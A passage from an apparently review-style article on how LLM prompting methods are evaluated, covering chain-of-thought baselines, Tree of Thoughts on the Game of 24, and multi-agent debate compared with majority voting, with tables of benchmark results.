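The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. Across the panel on MATH-500, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time, long requested answers 38.0%, and chains of thought 46.9%. Long requested answers closed about 70% of the gap between forced answers and chains of thought. They may have fallen short of full chains because a model writes less working when it has just been told to show none.

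### Which model gains more

Because *w* varies so much, the ranking of models by their gain from chain-of-thought depends on the baseline. If every model reasoned equally often in the control condition, all the gains would shrink alike and the ranking would stay the same. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more under each baseline. Switching baselines reversed the order of 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching to a different template under the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs.

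Some of these flips are between models with nearly equal gains and don't matter much. But of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines, 50 still changed order. The correction cut the number of misordered pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. Across the whole panel, an extra point of baseline accuracy on MATH-500 was associated with about one extra point of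 gain under the forced baseline but only 0.03 points under the requested one. A study that uses requested answers will therefore tend to understate how much written reasoning helps stronger models.

The choice of baseline also affects which models a team should run with chain-of-thought. Suppose a team can use it on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If it picks them by their gains over the forced baseline but runs the rest with a request for the final answer, accuracy on MATH-500 is 13.1 points lower per chosen model than if it had picked them by their gains over the requested baseline. The opposite mistake lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 points per chosen model on the three main benchmarks. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models does best by splitting its trial questions between the two baselines.

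### Five examples that reversed the result

Five-shot prompting puts five example questions, with only their answers, before the real one. Ariel and colleagues found that on GSM8K it lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average with requested answers and raised it by 2.87 points with forced answers.

Both figures are right. Under the requested baseline, the examples cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, because models copied the format and stopped writing out reasoning they would otherwise have done. The forced baseline left no reasoning to remove, so the examples gave only a small benefit from showing solved problems.

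Ariel and colleagues class a control prompt of examples with bare answers as unconstrained, since the model could in principle write anything after it. But if five such examples nearly eliminate spontaneous reasoning in newer models that are prone to it, the eight that Wei and colleagues used on older models in 2022 probably produced something close to a forced answer. Spontaneous reasoning in the control is therefore unlikely to have distorted the large gains in that paper much. It is a greater risk in later studies that dropped the examples and simply asked for the answer.

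On BIG-Bench Hard, examples caused a different distortion. They appeared to raise the score for requested answers by 21.7 points, but the gain was 1.4 points when the scoring rule also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, so the examples had mostly taught the models to put their answers in the box.

### Where the correction and the forced baseline fail

The correction did not work on HotpotQA. The two baselines disagreed on the order of 84 of 406 model pairs before the correction and 88 after it. Chain-of-thought added a median of only 0.7 points across the panel, so small differences were enough to reorder models. Length is also a poor sign of reasoning on this task because the correct answers are often long names. Only 20% of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained reasoning, and raising the limit to 64 tokens missed most of the answers that contained it. Anyone applying the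 formula to a task with long answers would first have to read a sample of the answers.

The forced baseline also has a problem, because starting a model's reply can change more than how much it reasons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long requested answers to only 4% of MATH-500 problems, so its two baselines should have agreed. But it scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the experimenters began the answer for it. The main result does not depend on this model, since without it the baselines still disagreed on about 18% of pairs on both mathematics benchmarks.

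Lei and colleagues met a related difficulty. They began four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open box, but did not cut the replies off. Mean accuracy on open-ended mathematics problems was 83.78% with thinking switched off and fell to 32.76% with this opening. Some models gave an answer, kept reasoning and then revised it, while others reasoned inside the box. The scorer counted only the first box, so the 51-point drop reflects both the loss of reasoning and the awkward format. The 16-token limit in Ariel and colleagues' version avoids most of this problem but occasionally cuts off a long answer.

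The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to ask a model for the final answer needs to know what chain-of-thought adds to that. Measuring the value of written reasoning requires a condition without any, and the forced baseline is the closest available. With flagship models that no longer accept a request to switch reasoning off, an experimenter can now get a direct answer only by asking for it in the prompt or writing the start of it.

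### Which kinds of task gain

Two years earlier, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) had asked in *To CoT or not to CoT?* which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought. They searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

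Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. They then separated planning from execution by having models first write a problem out as a program or a set of logical formulas. The plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Models improved more when they also worked through the plan step by step, and did better still when an ordinary program carried it out. Chain-of-thought seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results, which fits the 2022 finding that an equation without its working did not help on GSM8K.

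Reasoning in the control condition could have distorted these results. Sprague and colleagues checked that direct answers came early in the reply, which limits the risk. Any remaining distortion would work against their conclusion, because Lei and colleagues found the most unrequested reasoning on open-ended mathematics, where it would hide part of the gain. Ariel and colleagues retested the claim on BIG-Bench Hard and found that symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks under the requested baseline and 18.2 points more under the forced one. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025), which compared prompts within the same results table of each paper, also found clear gains in mathematics and less clear ones on other reasoning tasks.

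Writing out the reasoning hurts performance on a few tasks. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists learning an artificial grammar from examples, describing faces, and learning rules that have exceptions. People also often do these things without being able to explain how.

Sprague and colleagues add that direct answering should get as much compute as chain-of-thought, for instance by combining direct answers from several prompts.

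### What the instruction adds to models that already reason

For models that reason unprompted, the value of written reasoning and the value of asking for it have come apart.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, measured the second quantity for eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They used one scoring procedure throughout and compared techniques only on the same models and questions. On eight model configurations that ran without built-in reasoning, five ways of prompting a model to reason raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points over a direct prompt, and the differences among the five were not statistically significant. On four configurations that reason by default, none of these prompts changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

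Turning reasoning on had a much larger effect than prompting, at least for some models. It raised GPT-5.4 from 61.20% to 73.94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 only from 68.11% to 70.22%. Preet and colleagues checked their logs to make sure that neither model had used hidden reasoning tokens in the "off" condition, and they left GPT-5 out of this comparison because it had reasoned on 18.2% of questions without being asked. This check does not rule out reasoning in the visible reply, since the direct condition only asked models to answer without reasoning. Such reasoning may partly explain why GPT-5.4 gained six times as much as Claude Sonnet 4, and why prompting added only four points.

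Smaller and older models show a similar pattern. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For prompts with worked examples, it gives the best score across the numbers of examples tested and two ways of extracting the answer.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
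|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, tuned for mathematics | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The instruction raised Llama's score by 14 points and the other two models' scores by about 2. Llama sometimes answers before it reasons, while the other two usually write out their steps unprompted. The worked examples that once gave chain-of-thought prompting its advantage lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating another style and format distracts a model that has its own way of solving problems. If a paper still uses worked examples as its baseline, a new method could beat that baseline and still do worse than the bare question.

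The Generative AI Labs at the Wharton School reached much the same conclusion in their second report on prompting, published in 2025. As Ariel and colleagues summarise it, chain-of-thought prompts help models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and make a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. The report's controls were a request for the answer alone and the bare question. The finding stands as advice on whether to add the instruction, but Ariel and colleagues object to reading it as evidence about which models benefit from reasoning, because these controls shrink the measured gain of models that reason unprompted.

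### Prompts that lower the score

More elaborate prompts sometimes do worse than plain ones. One technique Preet and colleagues tested has the model write a background document and then answer based on it. On the models that reason by default, this reduced accuracy by 2.95 points, and a direct prompt beat it in 29 of 40 comparisons.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a prompt that told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine, use only the numbers in the problem and ignore common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 GSM8K problems with this prompt and 93 with a simple step-by-step instruction. In one of the four problems that made the difference, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o took off a quarter for absences and then also multiplied by 0.75. The strict prompt prevented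 this error. On GPT-5, the strict prompt scored lower than the simple one, 94.00% against 96.36% over 1,317 problems. Khan attributes the loss to the model taking the rules too literally. The GPT-4o result rests on four questions and one run of each, which is too little to establish that the strict prompt ever helped. The GPT-5 difference is more believable because it is about 31 questions.

The way a program reads the answer can outweigh all of these effects. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 one worked example, a rule that looked for the final number in a particular format scored it at 3.0%. When they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, the same solutions scored 86.9%. Preet and colleagues found that one technique, in which the model first makes up and solves its own practice questions, lost more than 30 points if the scorer read the first answer in the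 reply instead of the last.

A trivial change of wording can easily look like an improvement to a researcher who tests prompts on a few dozen questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first Wharton report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o 100 times each, with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question" in front. One question came out 61 points better with one phrasing, and another 63 points better with the other, but the two phrasings did not differ significantly over the whole set.

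## Tree search against chains of thought on the Game of 24

In 2023, Shunyu Yao and six co-authors proposed Tree of Thoughts, which searches among possible reasoning steps. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number exactly once, to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with one chain of thought and 74% with the tree. This is the largest gap in this literature, so it is worth asking how much of it comes from the search.

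### One puzzle, step by step

Yao (2023) released the code and prompts in *tree of thought llm*, so the procedure is easy to follow on a puzzle such as 4, 9, 10 and 13.

1. The program shows the model the four numbers, along with eight possible first moves for a different puzzle. The model lists moves of its own. Each combines two numbers and leaves three: 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, while 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13.
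2. For each move, the model sees only the numbers that are left. It tries a few sums and ends with "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program collects three such ratings and adds them up, counting 20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". Since (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, the numbers 4, 4 and 10 should score 60. Nothing makes 24 from 10, 13 and 13, so they should score 0.003.
3. The program keeps the five moves with the highest totals and drops the rest.
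4. It repeats the process from each of the five. In the second round, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and in the third, 4 × 6 = 24.
5. In a final round, the model merges its three equations into one expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. It then judges whether the expression uses every number once and comes to 24. The program returns up to five expressions, best-rated first.

The ratings can be wrong, which is one reason to keep five states instead of one. The rating prompt contains an example in which 5, 6 and 6 get only "likely", with a comment that the numbers are in a reasonable range, although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24.

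The single chain broke the problem into the same steps as the tree search. Its prompt contained five solved puzzles, each written as three equations with the remaining numbers after each one. For example, given 4, 9, 10 and 13 (one of the prompt's puzzles), a chain that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 can no longer reach 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of their first equation.

### The original test

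The puzzles came from 4nums.com, which ranks its 1,362 by how long people take to solve them. Yao and his co-authors used numbers 901 to 1000. These are harder than most on the site, but according to a dataset card on Hugging Face, 80–90% of people solve puzzles of this rank, in about 10 to 15 seconds.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, average | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought, average | 4% |
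| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9% |
| Direct answer, then up to ten rounds of refinement | 27% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one state per round | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five states per round | 74% |

Chain-of-thought prompting had a 4% success rate, lower than that of direct answering, so it was a weak baseline. The best of 100 chains, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains solved it, is a much stronger one.

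Taking the best of 100 chains, GPT-4 solved 49% of the puzzles. If each chain had the same 4% chance of success on every puzzle, GPT-4 would have solved about 98%. Its chains must therefore have had a fair chance on some puzzles and almost none on others, and sampling more chains would not have helped much with the second group.

The tree search generated fewer tokens per puzzle than 100 chains, about 5,500 against 6,700, but it cost more, $0.74 against $0.47. At the prices written into the code, 5,500 generated tokens cost only $0.33. The remaining $0.41 would pay for nearly 14,000 input tokens, which is plausible because each rating call has to read a long prompt with eight examples. The tree search therefore probably used about twice as many total tokens as the chains. For $0.74, the baseline could have run roughly 157 chains, though the additional 57 would probably have added little,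 for the reason given earlier.

Randomness also affects the scores. When Yao reran the experiment for the public code, tree search scored 69% instead of 74%, which is still 20 points above the best of 100 chains of thought.

### Which baselines were fair

Majority voting suits this puzzle badly. Both (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) solve the example above, so a vote that compares written answers splits the correct chains between them. Voting also works poorly when correct answers are rare, and here more than nine in ten chains were wrong. The 9% for self-consistency is therefore weak evidence of how tree search compares with repeated sampling in general.

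The refinement baseline had an advantage that the tree lacked. It received oracle feedback after each attempt and still reached only 27%.

Best of 100 also relies on knowing which answers are correct, which would normally disqualify it as a practical method. But anyone can check an expression in the Game of 24 with a line of code. A user with 100 candidate expressions and a calculator would get the 49%, so it is the right number to set against the tree's 74%. (The same user could also write a program that solves the puzzle outright, since there are at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 ways to choose the three operations. The puzzle is interesting only as a test of what a model can do without one.)

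Scoring the tree search raises a similar question, because it finishes with up to five expressions. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the five is correct would give it five attempts. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues found that with GPT-4 the top-rated expression was correct on 74% of puzzles, and at least one of the five was correct on 76%. The average expression was correct only 40% of the time. The final check evidently almost always puts a correct expression first when there is one, which is much easier than finding one.

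Later schemes have used looser scoring rules. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports that its search method solves 81% of 100 games with 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts uses, but it counts a game as solved if either of two runs succeeds. If the two runs were independent, each would have solved about 56%. Both runs tend to fail on the same games, so a single run probably solves between 56% and 81%, and it isn't clear that this beats the 74% from the original Tree of Thoughts.

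### The retest at matched budgets

Wang and colleagues also compared the tree with 100 chains on the same puzzles, using GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. For each method, the table gives the percentage of puzzles where the top-ranked answer was correct, the percentage where any answer was correct, and the average percentage of answers that were correct.

| Method | Top answer | Any answer | Average |
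|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 40 |
| 100 chains, GPT-4 | 17 | 56 | 7.6 |
| Tree, GPT-3.5 | 25 | 35 | 11 |
| 100 chains, GPT-3.5 | 4 | 46 | 2.5 |

With GPT-4, tree search did better than the other methods on every measure. Wang and colleagues found that it kept its lead when all methods had the same number of calls or tokens, because the others levelled off early. This matches the ceiling expected from the 98% calculation. The Game of 24 is an exception in their paper, where self-consistency usually matched or beat more elaborate methods on equal budgets.

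With GPT-3.5, they concluded that the tree lags well behind self-consistency, even after they rewrote its rating prompt to suit the weaker model. Their figures support this only when a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt is correct. By that measure, the chains solved 46% of puzzles and the tree 35%, but the chains had 100 attempts and the tree had five. When each method has to commit to one answer, the tree solves 25% and the chains 4%. The first comparison matters when something outside the model can check the answers, as it can for this puzzle. The chains therefore do better here if a checker picks out the correct answer, but not if a majority vote chooses it.

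In the retest, running the tree on all 100 puzzles with GPT-4 cost $159.87, or $1.60 per puzzle, more than twice Yao's figure at the same token prices. When GPT-3.5 did the rating and GPT-4 only proposed steps, the total fell to $33.53, while the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer fell only from 76% to 72%. GPT-4's rating of its own proposals had therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the cost. The version with GPT-3.5 ratings cost $0.34 per puzzle, less than Yao's 100 chains.

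Other settings mattered less than one might expect. Asking for one rating per state instead of three lowered the top-answer score by one point. Keeping three states instead of five raised it to 77%, which is within the noise. Keeping only one gave 65%, compared with 45% in the original paper. Wang and colleagues used a later GPT-4 version, which may explain some of this 20-point gap, but such a large difference between two runs of nominally the same method is a reason to be cautious about small differences elsewhere.

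### Proposing steps and judging them

If rating steps with a cheaper model lowers accuracy only slightly, the bottleneck may be the model's ability to propose good steps. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this. The top answer was correct on 68% of puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, but on 30% when the roles were swapped.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, tested the idea on open models of different sizes. They asked every method for five answers and reported the average success rate, so that no method benefited from more attempts. These are their results on the Game of 24, in per cent, with models of 2, 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges.

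| Model proposing steps | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree, 2B judge | Tree, 8B judge | Tree, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 33.4 | 33.8 |

With the 8B model proposing steps, tree search scored no better than a direct answer, whichever model judged them. With the 70B model proposing, tree search scored three times as high as a chain of thought. Replacing the 8B judge with the 70B one added almost nothing to the score.

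Chen and colleagues also measured how many of the proposed steps could still lead to 24. For all three models they tested, fewer than a quarter could in the first two rounds, which have up to 48 and 24 possible moves respectively. Larger models proposed more good steps than smaller ones. In the last round, the smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead of merging their own three equations.

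They conclude that generation matters more than judging, but the judge still has to be good enough. With the 2B judge, the 70B model's tree scored 10.8%, no better than a plain chain, and the 8B judge tripled that score. When Wang and colleagues had the program pick states at random, GPT-4's tree solved none of the puzzles with its top answer and 4% with any answer. A judge seems to need a minimum level of skill, beyond which more skill doesn't help. That may also explain why an earlier study, which Chen and colleagues cite, emphasized judging instead. It found that tree search beats simpler re-ranking only if the judge is right at least 90% of the time, but it tried only one generator.

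Chen and colleagues' set-up helped the tree in one way and hurt it in another. A program removed obviously invalid steps, such as those with the wrong numbers left over, before the judge saw them, and the chains had no such filter. But averaging over all five final answers puts the tree at a disadvantage, because its strength is ranking a correct answer first. Giving each method five answers does not equalise tokens, because the tree also writes its proposals and ratings.

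### A puzzle that suits search

Yao and his co-authors chose tasks on which they expected chains to fail. That is a reasonable way to show that a method can do something new, but it means the size of the gain is a poor guide to other tasks. The Game of 24 also suits search unusually well. The remaining numbers describe the state completely, so the judge needs to read only two or three numbers. Each round has a clear end, the search is three moves deep, and dead ends are often obvious from the size of the numbers.

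*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) computes each puzzle's width, a measure from automated planning. Width is roughly the number of facts about a state that a search must consider together to tell whether the state offers anything new. The puzzles had an average width of 1.74 and a maximum of 3, and a search that used this measure could discard 88.2% of states on average. These values are typical of the classic planning problems that simple search programs handle well.

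The researchers also did much of the design by hand. They made each step one equation, wrote a prompt for proposing steps, another with eight examples for rating them and a third with six examples for checking the result, and picked the weights of 20, 1 and 0.001. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of problem has to do this work again. For mini crosswords, the researchers switched to a different search order and new prompts.

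GPT-4 also did better on crosswords with tree search, getting 60% of words right and completing 4 of 20 puzzles, compared with 16% of words right with chains. The third task was to write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. GPT-4 rated the tree's passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence and the chains' 6.93. Human readers preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain's in 21, and saw little difference in the other 38.

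The gain nearly disappears on tasks that chains handle well. On GSM8K, a generic version of the tree search sampled five plans, voted for one, sampled five solutions based on it and voted again. It solved 90% of 100 questions, against 86% for one chain. On StrategyQA the scores were 83% and 82%. Differences of four questions and one question out of 100 could easily be chance, and the tree search made many more model calls.

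Chen and colleagues found a result in between on logic puzzles in which each of three characters either always lies or always tells the truth. Tree search raised the 70B model's score from 40.4% to 52.0% and the 8B model's from 17.7% to about 21%. Each puzzle has only eight possible answers, so a chain has much less to search through.

The choice of Game of 24 puzzles may also affect the results. *Chain or tree?* (2025) drew 100 puzzles at random instead of using numbers 901 to 1000, and reports success rates of 17% for direct answers, 28% for chains and 36% for the tree. The tree's lead over chains is 8 points, compared with 70 on puzzles 901 to 1000. The set-ups differ in other ways, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the puzzles alone.

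### Reasoning models on the same game

GPT-4's chains in the original test averaged 67 tokens (6,700 for 100 chains), just enough for three equations and an answer. The headline comparison of 4% and 74% success rates is therefore between a method that generated 67 tokens and one that generated 5,500. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens in a single chain, and can use them to try a move, see that it fails and go back.

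Reasoning models do far better in one pass. In early 2025, *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on two sets of games, and it solved 73% of the easier set and 27% of the harder one. In a quick test that March, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 did not do much better than o1 on the harder set. The most common mistake was deciding that no solution existed, and some models got stuck in seemingly endless chains.

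In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) ran a similar test in June 2025 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, again with an easier and a harder set. These models also struggled to search efficiently, and Rahman and Mishra interpret the errors as evidence that models execute known algorithms well but search poorly. Even so, o1 scored 73% on the easier set, compared with GPT-4's 4% in 2023, which suggests that reasoning models had learned to do a good deal of searching within one chain.

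These results are not directly comparable with Yao's because the puzzles were different. Rahman and Mishra also put 25 puzzles in one prompt, so the model had to divide its effort, whereas GPT-4 received one at a time. In the June test, they also barred the models from writing code. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what a single chain can do in late 2026.

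The original result still holds for the kind of model it tested. GPT-4 did not search within its chain, and a program that made it search improved its results greatly, even compared with 100 chains that used a similar number of generated tokens. The experiment did not include one long chain of up to 5,500 tokens, because GPT-4 would not have used that many. For a model that does, the tree has to beat that chain, and the 4% is no longer a relevant baseline. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) still cites the 4% as a sign that even frontier models have struggled with this kind of puzzle, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable reasoning methods are from run to run, still uses puzzles 901 to 1000 as its test set.

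## Debate between copies of a model against a majority vote

In multi-agent debate, copies of a model are meant to catch mistakes in one another's complete answers, whereas in tree search a model rates its own half-finished steps. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most common version. Each copy first solves the problem alone. The program then pastes the other copies' full solutions into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the most common answer.

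In one example from Du and colleagues, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses the number of rubies by trial and error and answers 225 gems. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. In the second round, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the third, both answer 595. A majority vote on the opening answers would have tied, so it could not have settled on 595. Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group reached the right one, which a vote cannot do.

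### The original claims

Du and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with three agents and two rounds on 100 problems per task. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One agent that reviews its answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

On GSM8K, the prompt told every agent to explain its reasoning, so the single agent was a fair chain-of-thought baseline. Debate used six calls and the vote only three, so those two methods were not fairly matched. The GSM8K scores also have standard errors of about four points, so debate's four-point lead over the vote could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for its 13-point lead on arithmetic.

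In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one debater propose an answer and instructed another to disagree, while a judge decided after each round whether they had found the solution. The researchers collected 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer. One example asks how many times a circle revolves when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four rather than the tempting three, because the trip around the larger circle adds a revolution.

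GPT-3.5 solved 28.0% of these questions with a chain of thought, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. But Liang and colleagues report setting the temperature to zero. If they also did so for self-consistency, its samples would have been nearly identical, and the vote could have added little to a single chain.

### The retest with twenty calls

Wang and colleagues gave every method the same budget of at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Debate used six agents for three rounds, a total of 18 calls, and self-consistency sampled up to 20 chains. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, the harder competition problems of MATH, the college-level problems of TheoremQA, a set of commonsense questions, and the multi-passage questions of HotpotQA. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and four other models gave similar results.

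Self-consistency beat debate on every dataset except HotpotQA, where the two performed about equally. The first six calls of the debate produced six independent answers, so the methods were identical up to that point. From the seventh call on, debate gained much less from each extra call than self-consistency did. This debate resembles Du and colleagues' version, so the result is less relevant to debates with a judge.

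The gap is wider in tokens than in calls because agents reread one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives how many independent chains cost as many total tokens as a debate. If each of K agents reads only the other agents' latest answers, a debate of T rounds costs as much as

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

chains, where r is the answer's share of a single chain's tokens, prompt included. With six agents, three rounds and r = 0.75, the result is 63 chains. An experimenter who matches calls would give the vote only 18.

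Counting calls can make other schemes look better than they are, too. Wang and colleagues built one that produced several answers per call. It appeared to beat self-consistency when they counted calls, but it never did so at an equal number of tokens.

Wang and colleagues also tested three other prompting schemes. Plan-and-solve asks the model to plan before it answers, and least-to-most prompting has it break the question into parts. Both can use the same repeated sampling and vote as ordinary chain of thought, but at equal budgets ordinary chain of thought did better in most cases. The exception was again HotpotQA, where plan-and-solve with a vote did better than chain of thought with a vote. Progressive hints, which feeds earlier answers back in as clues, did worst. Wang and colleagues conclude that the schemes' published gains come mainly from extra budget. With other models, though,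 a different prompt sometimes levelled off at a higher score than chain of thought, so a planning prompt may be worth trying inside a vote.

### Why a vote works

Wang and colleagues explain voting with a binomial model, which treats each chain as an independent coin toss that comes up correct with probability p. A vote of n chains is right if more than half are right:

P(vote is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

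where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k chains out of n. If p is 0.6 and n is 5, exactly three chains are right 35% of the time, four 26% and all five 8%, so the vote is right about 68% of the time. With 21 chains, this rises to about 83%. If p is 0.4, the vote of five is right only 32% of the time and the vote of 21 about 17%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours.

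A model's average accuracy on a dataset does not determine whether voting will help, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on half the dataset and a 30% chance on the other half. A majority vote of five chains is right 99% of the time on the easy half and 16% on the hard half. That averages 58%, slightly worse than the 60% that a single chain scores. Wang and colleagues selected questions on which most of the model's answers were wrong, and found that accuracy on them fell as they added samples.

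The model is too pessimistic when wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer then only has to be the most common one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote is almost always right if the correct answer is the single most probable one, even when its probability is far below half. But their guarantee is of little use for small groups, since it requires more than 100 agents when there are four options and the correct one has a 20-point lead.

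### How debate loses variety

The binomial model assumes that the agents' answers are independent, but in a debate they stop being independent after the first round. If five agents all gave the answer of the first to speak, their vote would be right 60% of the time in the example above, not 68%. Wang and colleagues measured how varied GPT-3.5's answers were in each round using entropy, which is zero when all agents agree and grows as their answers spread out. Entropy fell with every round of debate, while independently sampled answers stayed varied.

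Agreement is harmless if the agents agree on the right answer, but they may agree for poor reasons. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) show three agents answering a question about the feeling of having fun. Two choose "pleasure" and one chooses "laughter". After reading the replies, all three switch answers, so the majority changes from "pleasure" to "laughter" although nobody offered new evidence.

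Du and colleagues noticed the same readiness to agree and suggested that training models to follow instructions may cause it. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Debate as a martingale

Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. They model an agent's belief as an urn of balls in which each colour represents a possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

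Suppose the urn starts with ten balls, six of them in the colour of the correct answer, so that each agent has a 60% chance of being right. Five agents answer, and on average three are right. Adding those answers gives nine correct balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In a lucky round all five are right and the share rises to 73%, and in an unlucky one it falls, but these possibilities balance out. The same happens for any starting share p. With S balls and N answers, the expected new share is

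(pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

The theorem covers individual agents, and the exchange makes the vote slightly less accurate. In the urn example, a vote of five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% after it, because a lucky round raises the vote's accuracy less than an unlucky one lowers it. If the urn starts with a tenth of the weight, so that other agents' answers sway each agent more, the vote's accuracy after the exchange is 64.6%.

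The proof requires identical agents who all see one another's answers, or other set-ups in which an agent's belief matches the average of those it hears. Its most important assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the arguments behind them, which defenders of debate reject. The theorem therefore implies that debate works only if agents move towards correct answers more readily than towards wrong ones.

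Debate may lower a strong model's accuracy even when agents are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers agents that do each with a fixed probability. Suppose these probabilities are 30% and 10%. A round then raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, since 30% of the 40% who were wrong improve and 10% of the 60% who were right get worse. But it lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%. Accuracy stays the same if it starts at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

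### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared a debate among five agents with a majority vote on the answers those agents gave before debating, so the vote always used less compute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two small open models. The last row averages five multiple-choice sets on medicine, logic, commonsense and judgements of which reply is better.

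| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: one agent | Vote | Debate, two rounds | Llama-3.1-8B: one agent | Vote | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Multiple choice | 67.2 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 |

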